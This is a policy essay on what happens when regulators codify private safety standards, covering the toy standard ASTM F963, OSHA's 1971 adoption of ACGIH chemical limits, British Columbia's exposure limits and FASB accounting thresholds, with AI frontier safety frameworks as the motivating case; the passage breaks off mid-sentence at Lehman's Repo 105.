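# What happens to company-authored safety thresholds when regulators adopt them

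## How a private standard becomes law

Many of the safety rules that governments enforce began as private documents. Engineering societies, trade associations and companies write standards, which are technical specifications for making, testing or measuring something, and firms follow them voluntarily. A legislature or an agency codifies a standard when it makes following it a legal duty. The adopted text often contains a safety threshold, which is a stated limit or test that determines when something is forbidden or a duty begins. Examples include the maximum loudness of a toy and the highest concentration of a solvent that factory workers may breathe.

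AI companies now publish a new kind of private standard, the frontier safety framework. It sets out how a company tests its most capable models and what it will do if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon. These thresholds began as companies' promises about their own conduct. Laws and bills from 2025 and 2026 draw on those promises, much as earlier regulators drew on private rules for boilers, company accounts and bank capital.

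### Why governments borrow

In the United States, section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The Act codified existing federal policy, which had favoured private standards since the 1970s. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' rulemaking, explains the duty in Circular A-119. In the current version, OMB (2016) says that using private standards saves the government the cost of drafting, reduces the burden on firms and gives agencies access to private-sector expertise. Adopting a finished standard is also faster than writing a new one. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to OMB in writing.

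A private standard usually becomes law through incorporation by reference, which gives an outside document legal force by citing it in a law or rule. When Bremer (2013) surveyed the practice in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*, the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, contained more than 9,500 such citations of standards. Officials told her, as a rough guess, that printing every incorporated document in full would make the Code six or seven times as long.

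In principle, agencies that adopt private standards still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. OMB leaves that decision to them, and Bremer distinguishes technical standards, which cover matters such as a product's size or strength, from regulatory standards, which set the overall goal and which the agency should write itself. Safety thresholds involve both. A toy standard, for example, usually covers both how to measure loudness, which is a technical question, and how much noise a toddler may hear, which is a judgment about risk.

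### Four legal forms

An outside text can acquire legal force in four ways, which differ mainly in who controls the next revision.

| Form | What the law does | Who must act before a new text binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static adoption | Gives force to one dated edition | The agency, through a new rule | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1971 adopted a 1968 list of limits for workplace chemicals |
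| Dynamic adoption | Follows the standard as its author revises it | The author alone, unless the regulator objects | The US toy standard, ASTM F963 |
| Regulator-approved rules | Gives force to a standard-setting body's rules once a regulator approves them | The body, then the regulator | The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid |
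| Self-written plan | Binds each firm to a plan it wrote itself | The firm | California's SB 53 holds large AI developers to their own frontier safety frameworks |

### Why American law prefers a dated edition

Federal agencies mostly use static adoption because of two bodies of law, the first of which concerns publication. In 1935 the Supreme Court heard a case in which an agency had tried to enforce regulations that did not exist, and Congress responded by requiring agencies to publish their rules centrally. A rule that cites an outside document meets this requirement only if readers can identify the exact document. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) therefore limits approval to a single edition and excludes later amendments. The agency must state the title, date and edition, and it must publish a notice and amend the Code of Federal Regulations to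 switch editions.

The other body of law limits how far government may hand its powers to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers fix maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the firms they would bind. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and an agency approved, rejected or changed them.

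Both precedents still govern. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court applied them to a private company that projects the costs of a federal communications subsidy. The challengers argued that the Federal Communications Commission rubber-stamped the projections. Six of the nine justices held that the approval rate did not matter as long as nothing the company recommended could take effect without the agency's approval. On that reasoning, a regulator could accept every text a private body submits without violating the Constitution.

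Static adoption fits these rulings because the agency can read the text before making it binding. Dynamic adoption commits the agency to texts that nobody has written yet. Bremer argues that this would in effect give the agency's statutory authority to the private standard's author and deny the public the chance to comment on each change. OSHA gave the same two reasons in 2011 for refusing to cite the "latest editions" of standards in its rules.

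### The toy standard: dynamic adoption at work

Congress can do by statute what an agency may not do by rule, as it did for toys. ASTM International, a private standard-setting body, publishes F963, a specification that covers mechanical, chemical and other hazards in toys. Section 106 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made all but a few provisions of the 2007 edition mandatory from February 10, 2009.

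The same section governs later editions. ASTM must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) whenever it revises F963. The Commission then has 90 days to tell ASTM that it has determined the revision "does not improve the safety" of toys. If it objects, the old edition stays in force. Otherwise, the new edition becomes federal law 180 days after ASTM's notice.

Since the Act took effect, ASTM has revised the standard five times (in 2008, 2011, 2016, 2017 and 2023), according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024). The 2023 edition was still in force when CPSC published *Safety Standard for Toys* in December 2025. ASTM approved that edition on August 1, 2023 and notified the Commission on October 23. The Commission invited comments, received two, and voted 4–0 to let the edition take effect. It became binding on April 20, 2024, less than nine months after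 ASTM approved it.

The Commission's notices record no refusal of a whole edition, but in 2017 the Commission struck one sentence from an edition and accepted the rest. The sentence, which ASTM had added to the test method for noisy toys, in effect exempted push and pull toys from a limit of 85 decibels. It would have left them subject only to a limit designed for sudden sounds such as gunshots, although push toys make a steady popping or clacking noise. Pollitzer and DiMatteo (2017), two of the Commission's lawyers, reported in their briefing *Proposed Revision of ASTM F963 Mandatory Toy Standard* that ASTM had not put the sentence to a ballot and that the Commission's staff had not seen it before publication. The Commission also kept the 2007 section on toy chests, which ASTM left out of its 2011 edition, and was still recognising laboratories to test against it in 2017.

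The dispute over noise ended with the 2023 edition, which allows push and pull toys 94 decibels while a child is moving them. The reasoning was that a walking child's ear is farther from the toy's wheels than a seated child's ear is from a toy on a table. ASTM's calculation assumes that the ear is 63.5 centimetres from the source, that the test microphone is 50 centimetres from it, and that 92.3 decibels is acceptable at the ear. The permitted reading at the microphone is then 92.3 + 20 log₁₀(63.5/50), or about 94.4, which rounds to 94. CPSC judged the new limit as safe as the old one, but the old one was based on 90 decibels at the ear, which gives only about 92 in the same formula. The longer distance explains most of the increase, and the higher level allowed at the ear explains the rest.

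Fast adoption also causes problems. When ASTM accidentally dropped some wording about toy projectiles from its 2016 edition, the Commission had to relax enforcement of that section until ASTM repaired the text the following year. The 90-day limit leaves the Commission little spare time. CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2017) dates ASTM's notice of the 2016 edition to November 1 and the Commission's vote to January 25, five days before the deadline. Automatic updating also doesn't help when ASTM has written no requirements for a product. F963-23 has no performance requirements for neck floats, the inflatable rings that hold a baby's head above water, so the Commission wrote its own, as CPSC's *Mandatory Toy Safety Standards* (2025) records. The Commission also wrote its own requirements for water beads, which swell after a child swallows them and can block the gut.

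Whether an agency's silence should be enough to make law is still a fair constitutional question. Under the subsidy scheme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a figure was also "deemed approved" after 14 days, and the Supreme Court found this harmless because the agency had already reviewed the projections and set the figure itself by then. But an edition of the toy standard could in theory become binding with no review. The Commission has avoided the problem by voting on the 2016, 2017 and 2023 editions. Congress has extended the model beyond toys, and a 2026 CPSC notice applies the same 180-day default to full-size cribs.

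### Who writes the text

F963 is a private standard written by a mixed professional body. The chair of the responsible subcommittee, quoted by ASTM International, lists doctors, child-development experts, engineers, testing laboratories, academics and consumer representatives among its members, alongside industry. Other standards come from trade associations, which answer to the firms that pay for them. The oil industry's lobby, for example, wrote many of the standards for offshore drilling. It is rarer for a regulated firm to write its own standard alone. Banks that calculate their own risk for capital rules come close, and the AI companies' frontier safety frameworks are the clearest example. Since few older cases are purely company-written, they apply to AI thresholds only by analogy, and the analogy is weaker when the drafting committee is broader.

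OMB defines a voluntary consensus body by its procedures. It must be open to interested parties, prevent any single interest from dominating, give notice and time for objections, hear appeals, and reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. One company's internal policy could hardly qualify as a consensus standard. An agency might still use it, because OMB's circular permits other private standards where no suitable consensus standard exists. OMB kept that option in 2016 after commenters asked for it with emerging technologies in mind.

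A standards body can also share power less widely than its formal balance suggests. OMB warns agencies that membership fees and ways of participating may keep out small firms, public-interest groups and the general public. Even with ASTM's broad membership, the noise exemption was published without a vote.

### What codification may do to a threshold

The most obvious danger is that a standard freezes once it becomes law. A voluntary standard changes when its author publishes a new edition, but a codified one usually changes only when an agency completes a rulemaking, and agencies have more urgent work. Bremer found OSHA's rules still citing crane standards from the 1960s. Equipment on sale tends to follow the newest edition, so a builder with a modern and probably safer crane could technically be breaking the law. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body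 that studies agency procedure, lists updating among the three problems agencies often have with incorporation by reference. OMB tells agencies to review each incorporated standard every three to five years, but an agency may keep the old edition if adopting the new one would cost more than it is worth, provided it explains why. Five revisions of the toy standard suggest that freezing results from the legal form and that a different legal design can prevent it, at least where the author keeps updating the standard and the regulator keeps reviewing the updates.

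Gaming a rule means arranging facts, measurements or readings of a definition to meet the rule's wording but not its purpose. A firm has little reason to game a voluntary threshold, which it can ignore. Once crossing the threshold carries a penalty, the firm gains by staying just on the permitted side, whether or not it has reduced the danger. Bright-line tests, which depend on a fixed number or fact, are the most vulnerable to gaming because a firm can see exactly how far it may go. The wording around the number matters just as much. If the Commission had missed the push-toy sentence, a line in a test method would have removed a noise limit that was still 85 decibels on paper. It is unclear whether any toy maker sought that sentence, so the example shows only that an opportunity for gaming existed.

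A threshold may also entrench the firms already established when the rule is written. The worry in *Carter Coal* was that producers with the power to set terms for their rivals would tend to choose terms that suit themselves. This can happen without bad faith, because people who draft a standard naturally describe what their own firms already do, and newcomers then pay to conform. In 2012 a copy of the toy standard cost $71 and its European counterpart about $379, small sums for a large manufacturer. Testing is likely to be the heavier burden, since toy makers must pay an accredited outside laboratory to examine samples, and a small maker spreads that cost over fewer toys.

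The opposing prediction is that codification raises the minimum standard. Firms that helped write a voluntary standard probably meet most of it already, so the law changes little for them. It mainly affects firms that fall short, which must catch up or leave the market. On this view, even an ageing rule is better than a promise that a firm can drop when it becomes expensive.

The predictions are hard to tell apart. When a small manufacturer closes because it cannot afford the tests, the closure is evidence of entrenchment if its products were safe and of a higher floor if they were not. A rule can also raise the floor and then freeze. Lagging companies adjust in the first years after adoption, while the gap between the law and the newest edition of the standard it adopted opens slowly, so the same threshold might look like a success after five years and a failure after thirty.

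## Workplace chemical limits: the 1968 list that OSHA adopted in 1971

Most of the limits that OSHA enforces on chemicals in workplace air come from a list published in 1968 by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of specialists in measuring and controlling hazards at work. ACGIH calls its figures threshold limit values (TLVs) and has revised them regularly since. Most of OSHA's versions, the permissible exposure limits (PELs), have not changed since 1971.

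A TLV is a concentration in air that, in ACGIH's judgment, nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. Most TLVs are averages over a working day. A worker who spends four hours in air with 70 parts per million (ppm) of a solvent and four hours at 30 ppm has an average exposure of 50 ppm, which meets a limit of 50 ppm. For substances that act quickly, the TLV is instead a ceiling that the concentration should never exceed.

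### From a hygienists' list to federal law

Before 1971 the federal government had no rules on workplace hazards for industry in general, but it had made the 1968 TLVs binding on firms with government contracts under the Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created OSHA, and for two years section 6(a) let the agency make any existing "national consensus standard" or "established Federal standard" binding on private employers generally. OSHA did not have to invite comments or hold hearings, and it had to adopt such a standard unless it found that doing so would not improve safety or health. In 1971, the agency issued about 425 exposure limits this way, according to the later court ruling in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (Justia). Most came from the Walsh-Healey rules and some from the American Standards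 Association, another private body.

Walsh-Healey probably helped OSHA adopt the list. In a submission to British Columbia's regulator, the province's federation of labour (BCFED) quotes ACGIH as saying that TLVs are not consensus standards. If so, the list might not have qualified for section 6(a) on its own. But it already counted as federal law because Walsh-Healey had made it a condition for government contractors. OSHA could therefore adopt it even though ACGIH had never put the numbers through the balanced committee procedure that OMB expects of a consensus body.

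ACGIH accepted the new status with some unease. In the preface to *Threshold Limit Values for Chemical Substances in Workroom Air* (1973), it wrote that the TLVs "are now official federal standards for industrial air". It also warned readers not to use most of them as "fine lines between safe and dangerous concentrations" and said that only trained hygienists should apply them. A legal limit has to be a fine line, because inspectors must be able to tell a violation from compliance.

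### Who chose the numbers

ACGIH's members worked for government agencies and universities, so the TLVs were a professional body's standard, not a company's policy. But the committee that set them had little data. Companies held most of the exposure measurements and medical records, and no law required them to share these. In 1969, Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist who chaired the committee, called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic".

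For *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) read ACGIH's published justification for every chemical on its 1986 list and noted where it relied on unpublished company material. They counted 104 limits, out of fewer than 600, for which such material was important, including 15 for which it was the only evidence. They acknowledged that deciding what was "important" took judgment. They could find written copies of far less than half of the material, and Stokinger told them that some of it had come by telephone.

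Committee minutes from 1972 to 1976 showed a more direct conflict of interest. Employees of Dow Chemical and DuPont, whom ACGIH listed as consultants, had primary responsibility for limits on their employers' products. Dow's representative handled the pesticide Dursban, for example, and DuPont's handled MOCA, a carcinogen. These arrangements began in 1970, too late to affect the list that OSHA adopted, but they are relevant to the later lists, which OSHA used in 1989.

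There is some evidence of company influence before 1968 as well. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo that called giving ACGIH data particularly important where the company thought a TLV was "too low". The arsenic limit's history is more troubling. ACGIH raised the limit from 100 to 500 micrograms per cubic metre in 1948, the same year that researchers published strong evidence of lung and skin cancer at a factory making arsenic sheep dip. In 1962 the committee supported the higher figure with a confidential report from a smelting company's medical director. OSHA adopted 500 along with the other limits in 1971 and replaced it with 10 in 1978, after a separate rulemaking on arsenic.

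Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, checked the TLVs against the studies the committee itself had cited. From the sources for the 1976 list, they kept those that reported both a measured exposure and the number of people affected, which left 158 groups of people and 70 substances. Among people exposed at or below the TLV, 17% had suffered an adverse effect. For irritants, 93 of 174 such people had. The same check on the 1986 list gave 14% overall.

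Roach and Rappaport then compared the TLVs with the health effects and the exposures reported in the studies. If the committee had set the limits by health effects, people exposed close to a TLV should have been affected more often than people exposed well below it. The 1976 data showed almost no such relationship (r² = 0.005, where r² is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for). The TLVs matched the reported exposures much better, with an r² of 0.26 for the 1976 list and 0.61 for the 1986 list. They concluded that the TLVs mostly reflected what the committee thought industry could already achieve.

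The 17% is a rough figure. Half the groups had no more than about ten people, while a single group of 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl made up over 40% of the total. Without that group, the share affected rises to 27%. Limits would also track exposures to some degree even if the committee had considered only health, because firms tend to keep very toxic substances at lower concentrations. Roach and Rappaport's check of individual limits is more convincing. For 21 of the 28 they examined, the committee's own sources had reported adverse effects below the limit. For example, half of one group of chemical workers developed chloracne, a skin disease, at a tenth of the TLV.

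Stokinger defended the list in 1988, writing that in more than 40 years there had been no case of serious health effects where exposures stayed at or below the TLVs. Part of the disagreement is over the word "serious". All ten volunteers who breathed butyl alcohol at its limit of 50 ppm felt pronounced throat irritation. Roach and Rappaport counted this as an adverse effect, but Stokinger might not have.

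If Roach and Rappaport are right, OSHA's adoption of the list mainly turned existing industrial practice into law, which costs established firms little and leaves in place whatever harm that practice causes. Adoption may also have helped firms in lawsuits. Castleman and Ziem describe a "TLV defense", in which a manufacturer argues that it could not have foreseen harm from exposures below the limit. A high limit is enough to help a firm in this way, even if the firm doesn't game how the limit is defined.

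### Why the limits stopped changing

ACGIH kept revising its list after 1971. By 1987 the list included 168 substances that OSHA did not regulate and stricter limits for 234 that it did (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991, *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard*). OSHA did not keep up because Congress had made it far easier to adopt a limit during the two-year window than to change one afterwards.

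Since the window closed, section 6(b) of the Act has governed almost every change. OSHA must publish a proposal, take comments and hold a public hearing if anyone asks for one. It must then justify the new limit in several steps:

1. It must show that workers face a significant risk of material harm at current exposures. The Supreme Court imposed this requirement in 1980, when it struck down a stricter limit for benzene. The Court suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could be significant, and OSHA has used that figure as a benchmark.
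2. It must show that the new limit would remove or substantially reduce the risk.
3. It must show that the limit is technologically feasible, which means that the affected industries can meet it with equipment that exists or is within reach.
4. It must show that the limit is economically feasible. The cost may ruin some marginal firms, but it must not threaten an industry's existence or competitive structure.

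OSHA has to establish feasibility industry by industry, and a court can then review the whole record under a stricter test than courts usually apply to agency rules. None of the 1971 limits had to meet these requirements. By 1988, OSHA had completed only 24 standards for specific substances under section 6(b).

### The 1989 update and the court ruling

In January 1989, OSHA tried to update its limits through a single rule, the Air Contaminants Standard, which covered 428 substances. It lowered the limits for 212 substances, set limits for 164 that had none, and left nearly all the rest unchanged. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year. About 90% of the new limits were identical to the TLVs.

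OSHA said it used the TLVs because no other list was ready, which Robinson and colleagues disputed. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, is required by law to recommend exposure limits to OSHA. OSHA gave NIOSH six weeks to comment on the draft. NIOSH later testified that the limits for 98 substances were too weak. NIOSH had its own recommendations for 59 of the 98, 50 of them numerical. For these 50 substances, OSHA's limits were a median of 2.5 times and a maximum of 1,000 times as high as NIOSH's. OSHA also left out 42 substances for which NIOSH had recommendations but ACGIH had no TLV.

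These ratios exaggerate the general gap because they cover only substances on which NIOSH had objected. OSHA must also consider whether industry can afford or achieve its limits, which NIOSH does not do. Still, the comparison shows how firmly the private list had become OSHA's starting point. OSHA used the TLVs to decide which substances to cover and consulted NIOSH, the government's own institute, late.

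Industry groups sued, arguing that the rule's evidence was inadequate. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also sued, arguing that the limits were systematically too weak. On July 7, 1992, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down all 428 limits.

The court held that OSHA may rely on ACGIH, a private organisation, as it would on any expert consultant, and that it may regulate many substances in one rule. But OSHA still had to make the required findings for each substance, and the court found that it had not. For most substances, the agency summarised some studies and announced a limit without estimating the risk or explaining why it had chosen that number. Its feasibility analysis used very broad categories of industry. To decide whether dry cleaners could afford a new limit on the solvent perchloroethylene, OSHA had compared their costs with the sales and profits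 of a sector that also included barbers, shoe repairers and funeral homes.

Some of the limits were also too weak by OSHA's own estimate. The agency estimated that its limit for vinyl bromide would still allow 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime, and its only explanation was that it lacked time and resources. The judges accepted that a detailed analysis of all 428 substances may have been impossible on OSHA's timetable, but they said Congress would have to amend the Act before OSHA could set limits without one, according to Justia's text of the ruling.

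The AFL-CIO had helped overturn limits that it wanted OSHA to strengthen. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court should have left the unchallenged limits in force and sent only the contested ones back to OSHA. Instead, OSHA returned to enforcing the older limits on March 22, 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

### Chloroform in numbers

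Chloroform, a solvent, is an example of how the ruling affected a single substance. OSHA adopted a limit of 50 ppm in 1971. ACGIH's 1973 booklet lists the same TLV, equal to 240 milligrams per cubic metre, but already marks it for change.

By 1989 the TLV had fallen to 50 milligrams per cubic metre (about 10 ppm), and OSHA set its new limit lower, at 10 milligrams per cubic metre (about 2 ppm). These conversions use 4.8 milligrams per cubic metre for each ppm (240 ÷ 50).

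| | OSHA's limit | ACGIH's TLV |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 50 ppm | 50 ppm, marked for change |
| 1989 | 2 ppm | 10 ppm |
| 2013 | 50 ppm | 10 ppm |

After the ruling, the federal limit was again 25 times the one OSHA had considered justified in 1989. *The truth that sickens and kills* (Johnson, 2013), the source of the 2013 figures, also reports that California, which runs its own workplace safety programme, enforced an eight-hour limit of 2 ppm. Factories in California therefore had to meet a standard that federal law had applied nationwide for about four years and then dropped.

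### British Columbia's alternative

The Canadian province of British Columbia tried to avoid this problem through dynamic adoption. Its regulation requires employers to keep exposures within ACGIH's TLVs "except as otherwise determined by WorkSafeBC", the province's workplace safety regulator (WorkSafeBC, *2025 New or Revised ACGIH Threshold Limit Values and B.C. Exposure Limits*, 2026). Read alone, the rule automatically makes each new TLV law.

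In practice the exception has become the normal route. WorkSafeBC (2003) approved a table of substances whose limits differ from the TLVs, which at first had 169 entries. Whenever ACGIH publishes new or revised TLVs, WorkSafeBC now adds those substances to the table with their existing limits, which stay in force unless its board adopts the new ones. This default is the opposite of the one for American toys.

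The review covers much of what ACGIH says a regulator should do before making a TLV binding. According to WorkSafeBC's *Exposure Limits (ELs)*, a committee checks the evidence of health effects, whether commercial laboratories in North America have a validated way to measure the substance, and whether there are other problems in implementation. This takes years. In November 2021 the board adopted selected TLVs from 2016 to 2018, which took effect in March 2022 under WorkSafeBC's *Decision on the New and Revised B.C. Exposure Limits* (2021). Selected TLVs from 2019 and 2020 did not follow until May 2024, according to WorkSafeBC's *Decision on the New and Revised B.C. Exposure Limits* (2024).

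The province moved faster in April 2025, when the board approved four years of TLVs (2021 to 2024) together in WorkSafeBC's *Decision on Prevention Manual Item R.48-1 Exposure Limits Resolution* (2025). New limits for hexane, xylene and several other substances took effect on June 20, according to OHS Insider's *British Columbia Laws & Announcements* (2025). COCA, a council of construction associations in the province, lists ten substances for which the board kept the old limits because of problems with sampling. The board also postponed a decision on benzene so that WorkSafeBC could study the health evidence further.

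So British Columbia's limits are usually a few years behind ACGIH's, while most of OSHA's are several decades behind. But the province has to run a permanent review programme and maintain a growing list of exceptions. BCFED puts that list at about 370 substances and complains that it omits ACGIH's notes on which chemicals cause cancer, allergic sensitisation or reproductive harm. Workers must look these up in a separate document. We can't tell from the dates alone how many illnesses the newer limits prevented.

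### An old limit or none

ACGIH published another set of TLVs in June 2026, and British Columbia added them to its queue for review. They do not change OSHA's limits in the United States, although chemical suppliers there must list current TLVs on their products' safety data sheets.

OSHA says on its website that many of its permissible exposure limits (PELs) are "outdated and inadequate for ensuring ...". Since 1970 it has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 agents. By 2015, 95% of its limits had not changed since 1971, according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015). OSHA now lists the PELs online beside the stricter limits from California, NIOSH and ACGIH, and recommends that employers consider using the stricter limits instead. When OSHA introduced these tables in 2013, its head, David Michaels, said some workers cleaning up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill had become sick at exposures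 below the PELs. He also said inspectors would not cite employers for exceeding the alternative limits.

Many employers still work to the legal limits. In a survey of safety staff, ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* found that 85% used the PELs, 35% used TLVs and 24% used their own company's limits, which were almost always stricter than OSHA's. OSHA notes that many large companies have adopted such internal limits. The frozen PELs therefore don't seem to protect large firms from smaller rivals and, if anything, favour firms that spend less on controlling exposure. The dry cleaners' challenge in 1992 suggests that small firms had more to fear from the attempt to tighten the limits.

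The case for the 1971 decision is that most of the chemicals it covered would probably have no federal limit today if OSHA had waited to justify each limit separately. Adopting existing limits gave OSHA about 425 in one year, while its ordinary procedure has produced 16 new ones in more than five decades. An old limit still lets an inspector act against the worst exposures, and the 1978 arsenic rule shows that OSHA can replace a bad limit when it concentrates on a single substance. Even Robinson and colleagues, who thought the 1989 update relied on the wrong list, called covering 428 substances at once an important accomplishment.

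This defence is a strong argument for adopting the list but a much weaker one for leaving it unchanged. Congress let OSHA adopt hundreds of private limits without findings of risk or feasibility, then required those findings for almost every later correction. A fast procedure for revising the limits, with a deadline for OSHA to accept or reject each new TLV, might have kept most of the benefit, but it would also have given the companies that supplied ACGIH's data more reason to influence the next list.

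## Accounting principles: numerical tests and the deals built around them

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies that sell shares to the public to follow accounting principles written by a private board. When the board changes a principle, the change binds companies without a new SEC rule, a flexibility that OSHA's chemical limits lack. Even so, the board's numerical test for leases stayed in force for about forty years while companies wrote contracts to fall just short of it.

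Accounting thresholds determine what a company must disclose to investors, such as whether a contract appears as debt on its balance sheet. They do not limit a physical danger, so they are only a loose analogy for safety thresholds. They are still useful for comparison. Gaming leaves better records in accounting than in most fields, because companies publish their accounts and investigators can read a company's emails after it collapses.

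### How the private rules gained legal force

The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 gave the SEC power to prescribe accounting methods, but the SEC left most of the work to the accounting profession. In Accounting Series Release No. 4 (1938), it said it would presume financial statements misleading if they followed principles without "substantial authoritative support". Committees of the accountants' professional institute supplied that support for the next 35 years. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), an independent body with full-time members, took over in 1973. In Accounting Series Release No. 150, issued that December, the SEC recognised FASB's pronouncements as authoritative unless the SEC decided otherwise.

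After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress wrote conditions for this arrangement into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under section 108, the SEC may recognise a private body's principles only if most of the body's trustees have had no ties to an accounting firm for at least two years. The body must also have procedures for acting promptly on new accounting problems, and it must consider the need to keep its standards current. SEC (2003), a policy statement, concluded that FASB met the conditions. The SEC kept its own power to set principles but noted that it had rarely refused a FASB standard.

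FASB's parent body, the Financial Accounting Foundation, appoints the board's members (seven in 2003). The SEC expects the foundation to consult it before each appointment. Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed the board's funding by requiring companies that issue securities to pay an annual fee to support it, as a 2003 SEC release explains. A company that dislikes a proposed standard cannot withhold this fee as it could a donation.

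This is dynamic adoption with a regulator able to step in, much like the American toy standard. FASB is also more independent of the firms that must follow its standards than a trade association would be. If static adoption and industry authorship were the only causes of bad thresholds, accounting should have avoided most of the trouble.

### The lease test of 1976

An airline that needs a new aircraft can buy it with a loan, which appears on its balance sheet as debt, or lease it. Before 1976, a lease rarely appeared on the balance sheet, even if it lasted most of the aircraft's life and left the airline with nearly all the risks of ownership.

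FASB's Statement No. 13 (FAS 13), issued in 1976, required companies to treat such a lease as a purchase with borrowed money. It called this a capital lease, and the company had to record both the asset and the debt. Any other lease was an operating lease. The company then recorded only the rent as it fell due and disclosed its future payments in the notes to its accounts. A lease was a capital lease if it met any of these tests:

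- The company would own the asset by the end of the lease.
- The company could buy the asset at a price well below its expected value at that time.
- The lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's estimated economic life.
- The present value of the minimum payments was at least 90% of the asset's fair value.

Present value is what future payments are worth today, discounted for interest. Suppose a machine is worth $1 million and has a ten-year economic life. A seven-year lease covers 70% of that life, which is below the 75% threshold. If the company pays at the end of each year and the interest rate is 8%, the present value of the payments is the annual payment multiplied by (1 − 1.08⁻⁷)/0.08, or about 5.206.

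| Annual payment | Present value | Share of the machine's value | Debt on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $172,600 | $898,600 | 89.9% | None |
| $172,900 | $900,200 | Just over 90% | $900,200 |

An extra $300 a year therefore adds about $900,000 to the company's reported debt. If the company has $1 million of other debt and $1 million of shareholders' equity, its debt-to-equity ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.9, which could break the terms of a bank loan. Yet the company has promised to pay about $1.2 million over seven years with or without the extra $300.

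The all-or-nothing test also meant that a one-month rental and a ten-year lease of the same building could both count as operating leases, which had almost no effect on the balance sheet.

### How companies responded

Many companies began restructuring their leases as soon as FASB issued the standard, according to a June 2005 report to Congress by the SEC's staff. Banks, lawyers, accountants and insurers helped them. Over the next thirty years, the staff wrote, lease structuring became an industry, and leases clustered just below the thresholds that would have put them on the balance sheet.

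The staff estimated that American public companies had committed to $1.25 trillion in future payments under noncancelable operating leases. They examined the filings of the 100 largest companies and 100 others chosen at random, then scaled up to about 10,100 companies. Operating lease commitments in the sample were more than 12 times capital lease commitments. The staff estimated that the ratio for all companies was more than 25 to 1.

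The $1.25 trillion is a rough estimate. The 100 largest companies reported about $196 billion of it. Almost all the rest comes from scaling up the $10.5 billion reported by the 100 randomly selected companies, so a few unusual companies in that sample could have changed the total considerably. The figure also adds up future payments without discounting them. On the staff's illustrative assumptions (equal payments over five or ten years and 8% interest), the present value would be between about $840 billion and $1 trillion.

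The estimate also does not measure gaming, because many operating leases were ordinary rentals that nobody had designed around the 90% test. The staff collected only each company's total commitments, which cannot show how many individual leases stood at 89% rather than 60%. Their claim about clustering is based on experience with companies' filings.

*Economic Consequences of Accounting Standards* (Imhoff and Thomas, 1988) gives better evidence that FAS 13 changed companies' behaviour. It reports a systematic shift after the standard from capital leases to operating leases and to financing other than leases. The standard had mostly moved information about capital leases from the notes to the balance sheet, so attentive investors learned little new. Companies changed their financing anyway, apparently because the move worsened the ratios that lenders and analysts calculate from the balance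 sheet.

FAS 13 still improved on the earlier practice of leaving almost every lease off the balance sheet. The SEC's staff thought the standard would have had a much better reputation if companies had kept signing the kinds of leases that existed when FASB wrote it. Its thresholds may have been reasonable for the leases of 1976, but companies then replaced those leases with ones designed to stay below the thresholds.

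It is harder to tell whether established companies gained over rivals. Large companies can more easily pay for specialist advice, but leasing off the balance sheet was common among companies of all sizes. In the staff's sample, 91% of the largest companies and 63% of the random group reported operating leases. The advisers are the clearest beneficiaries, and the staff expected them and their clients to resist any major change to the test.

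### Enron's 3% investors

Enron exploited a different percentage. A company could set up a separate entity to hold assets and debts, and could generally leave it out of its own accounts if an independent investor had voting control and had contributed at least 3% of the entity's assets. An entity with $100 million of assets so needed only $3 million from an outsider. The outsider's votes often gave it little control because Enron had fixed the entity's activities in advance.

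Enron combined such entities with other accounting techniques, such as disguising loans as commodity trades. Its bankruptcy examiner calculated that without these techniques and entities together, Enron would have reported debt of $22.1 billion for 2000 instead of $10.2 billion. The 3% rule therefore explains only part of the difference.

### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, used a type of repurchase agreement, or repo, to make its debts look smaller. An ordinary repo is a short loan with securities as collateral. A bank hands over about $102 of securities, receives $100 in cash, and buys the securities back a few days later for $100 plus interest. The bank keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records the $100 as debt.

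FASB's Statement No. 140 allowed a bank to record a repo as a sale if it had given up control of the securities. A bank that had promised to buy them back normally kept control, but only if it held enough cash from the deal to cover "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them. Otherwise, it might be unable to replace the securities if the other party failed to return them. FASB's example of an arrangement that clearly met this guideline was cash equal to 98% of the securities' value, adjusted daily. It said other arrangements typically fell well outside the guideline.

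An ordinary repo meets this description, since $100 is about 98% of $102. Lehman designed its version, which it called Repo 105, to fail the test:

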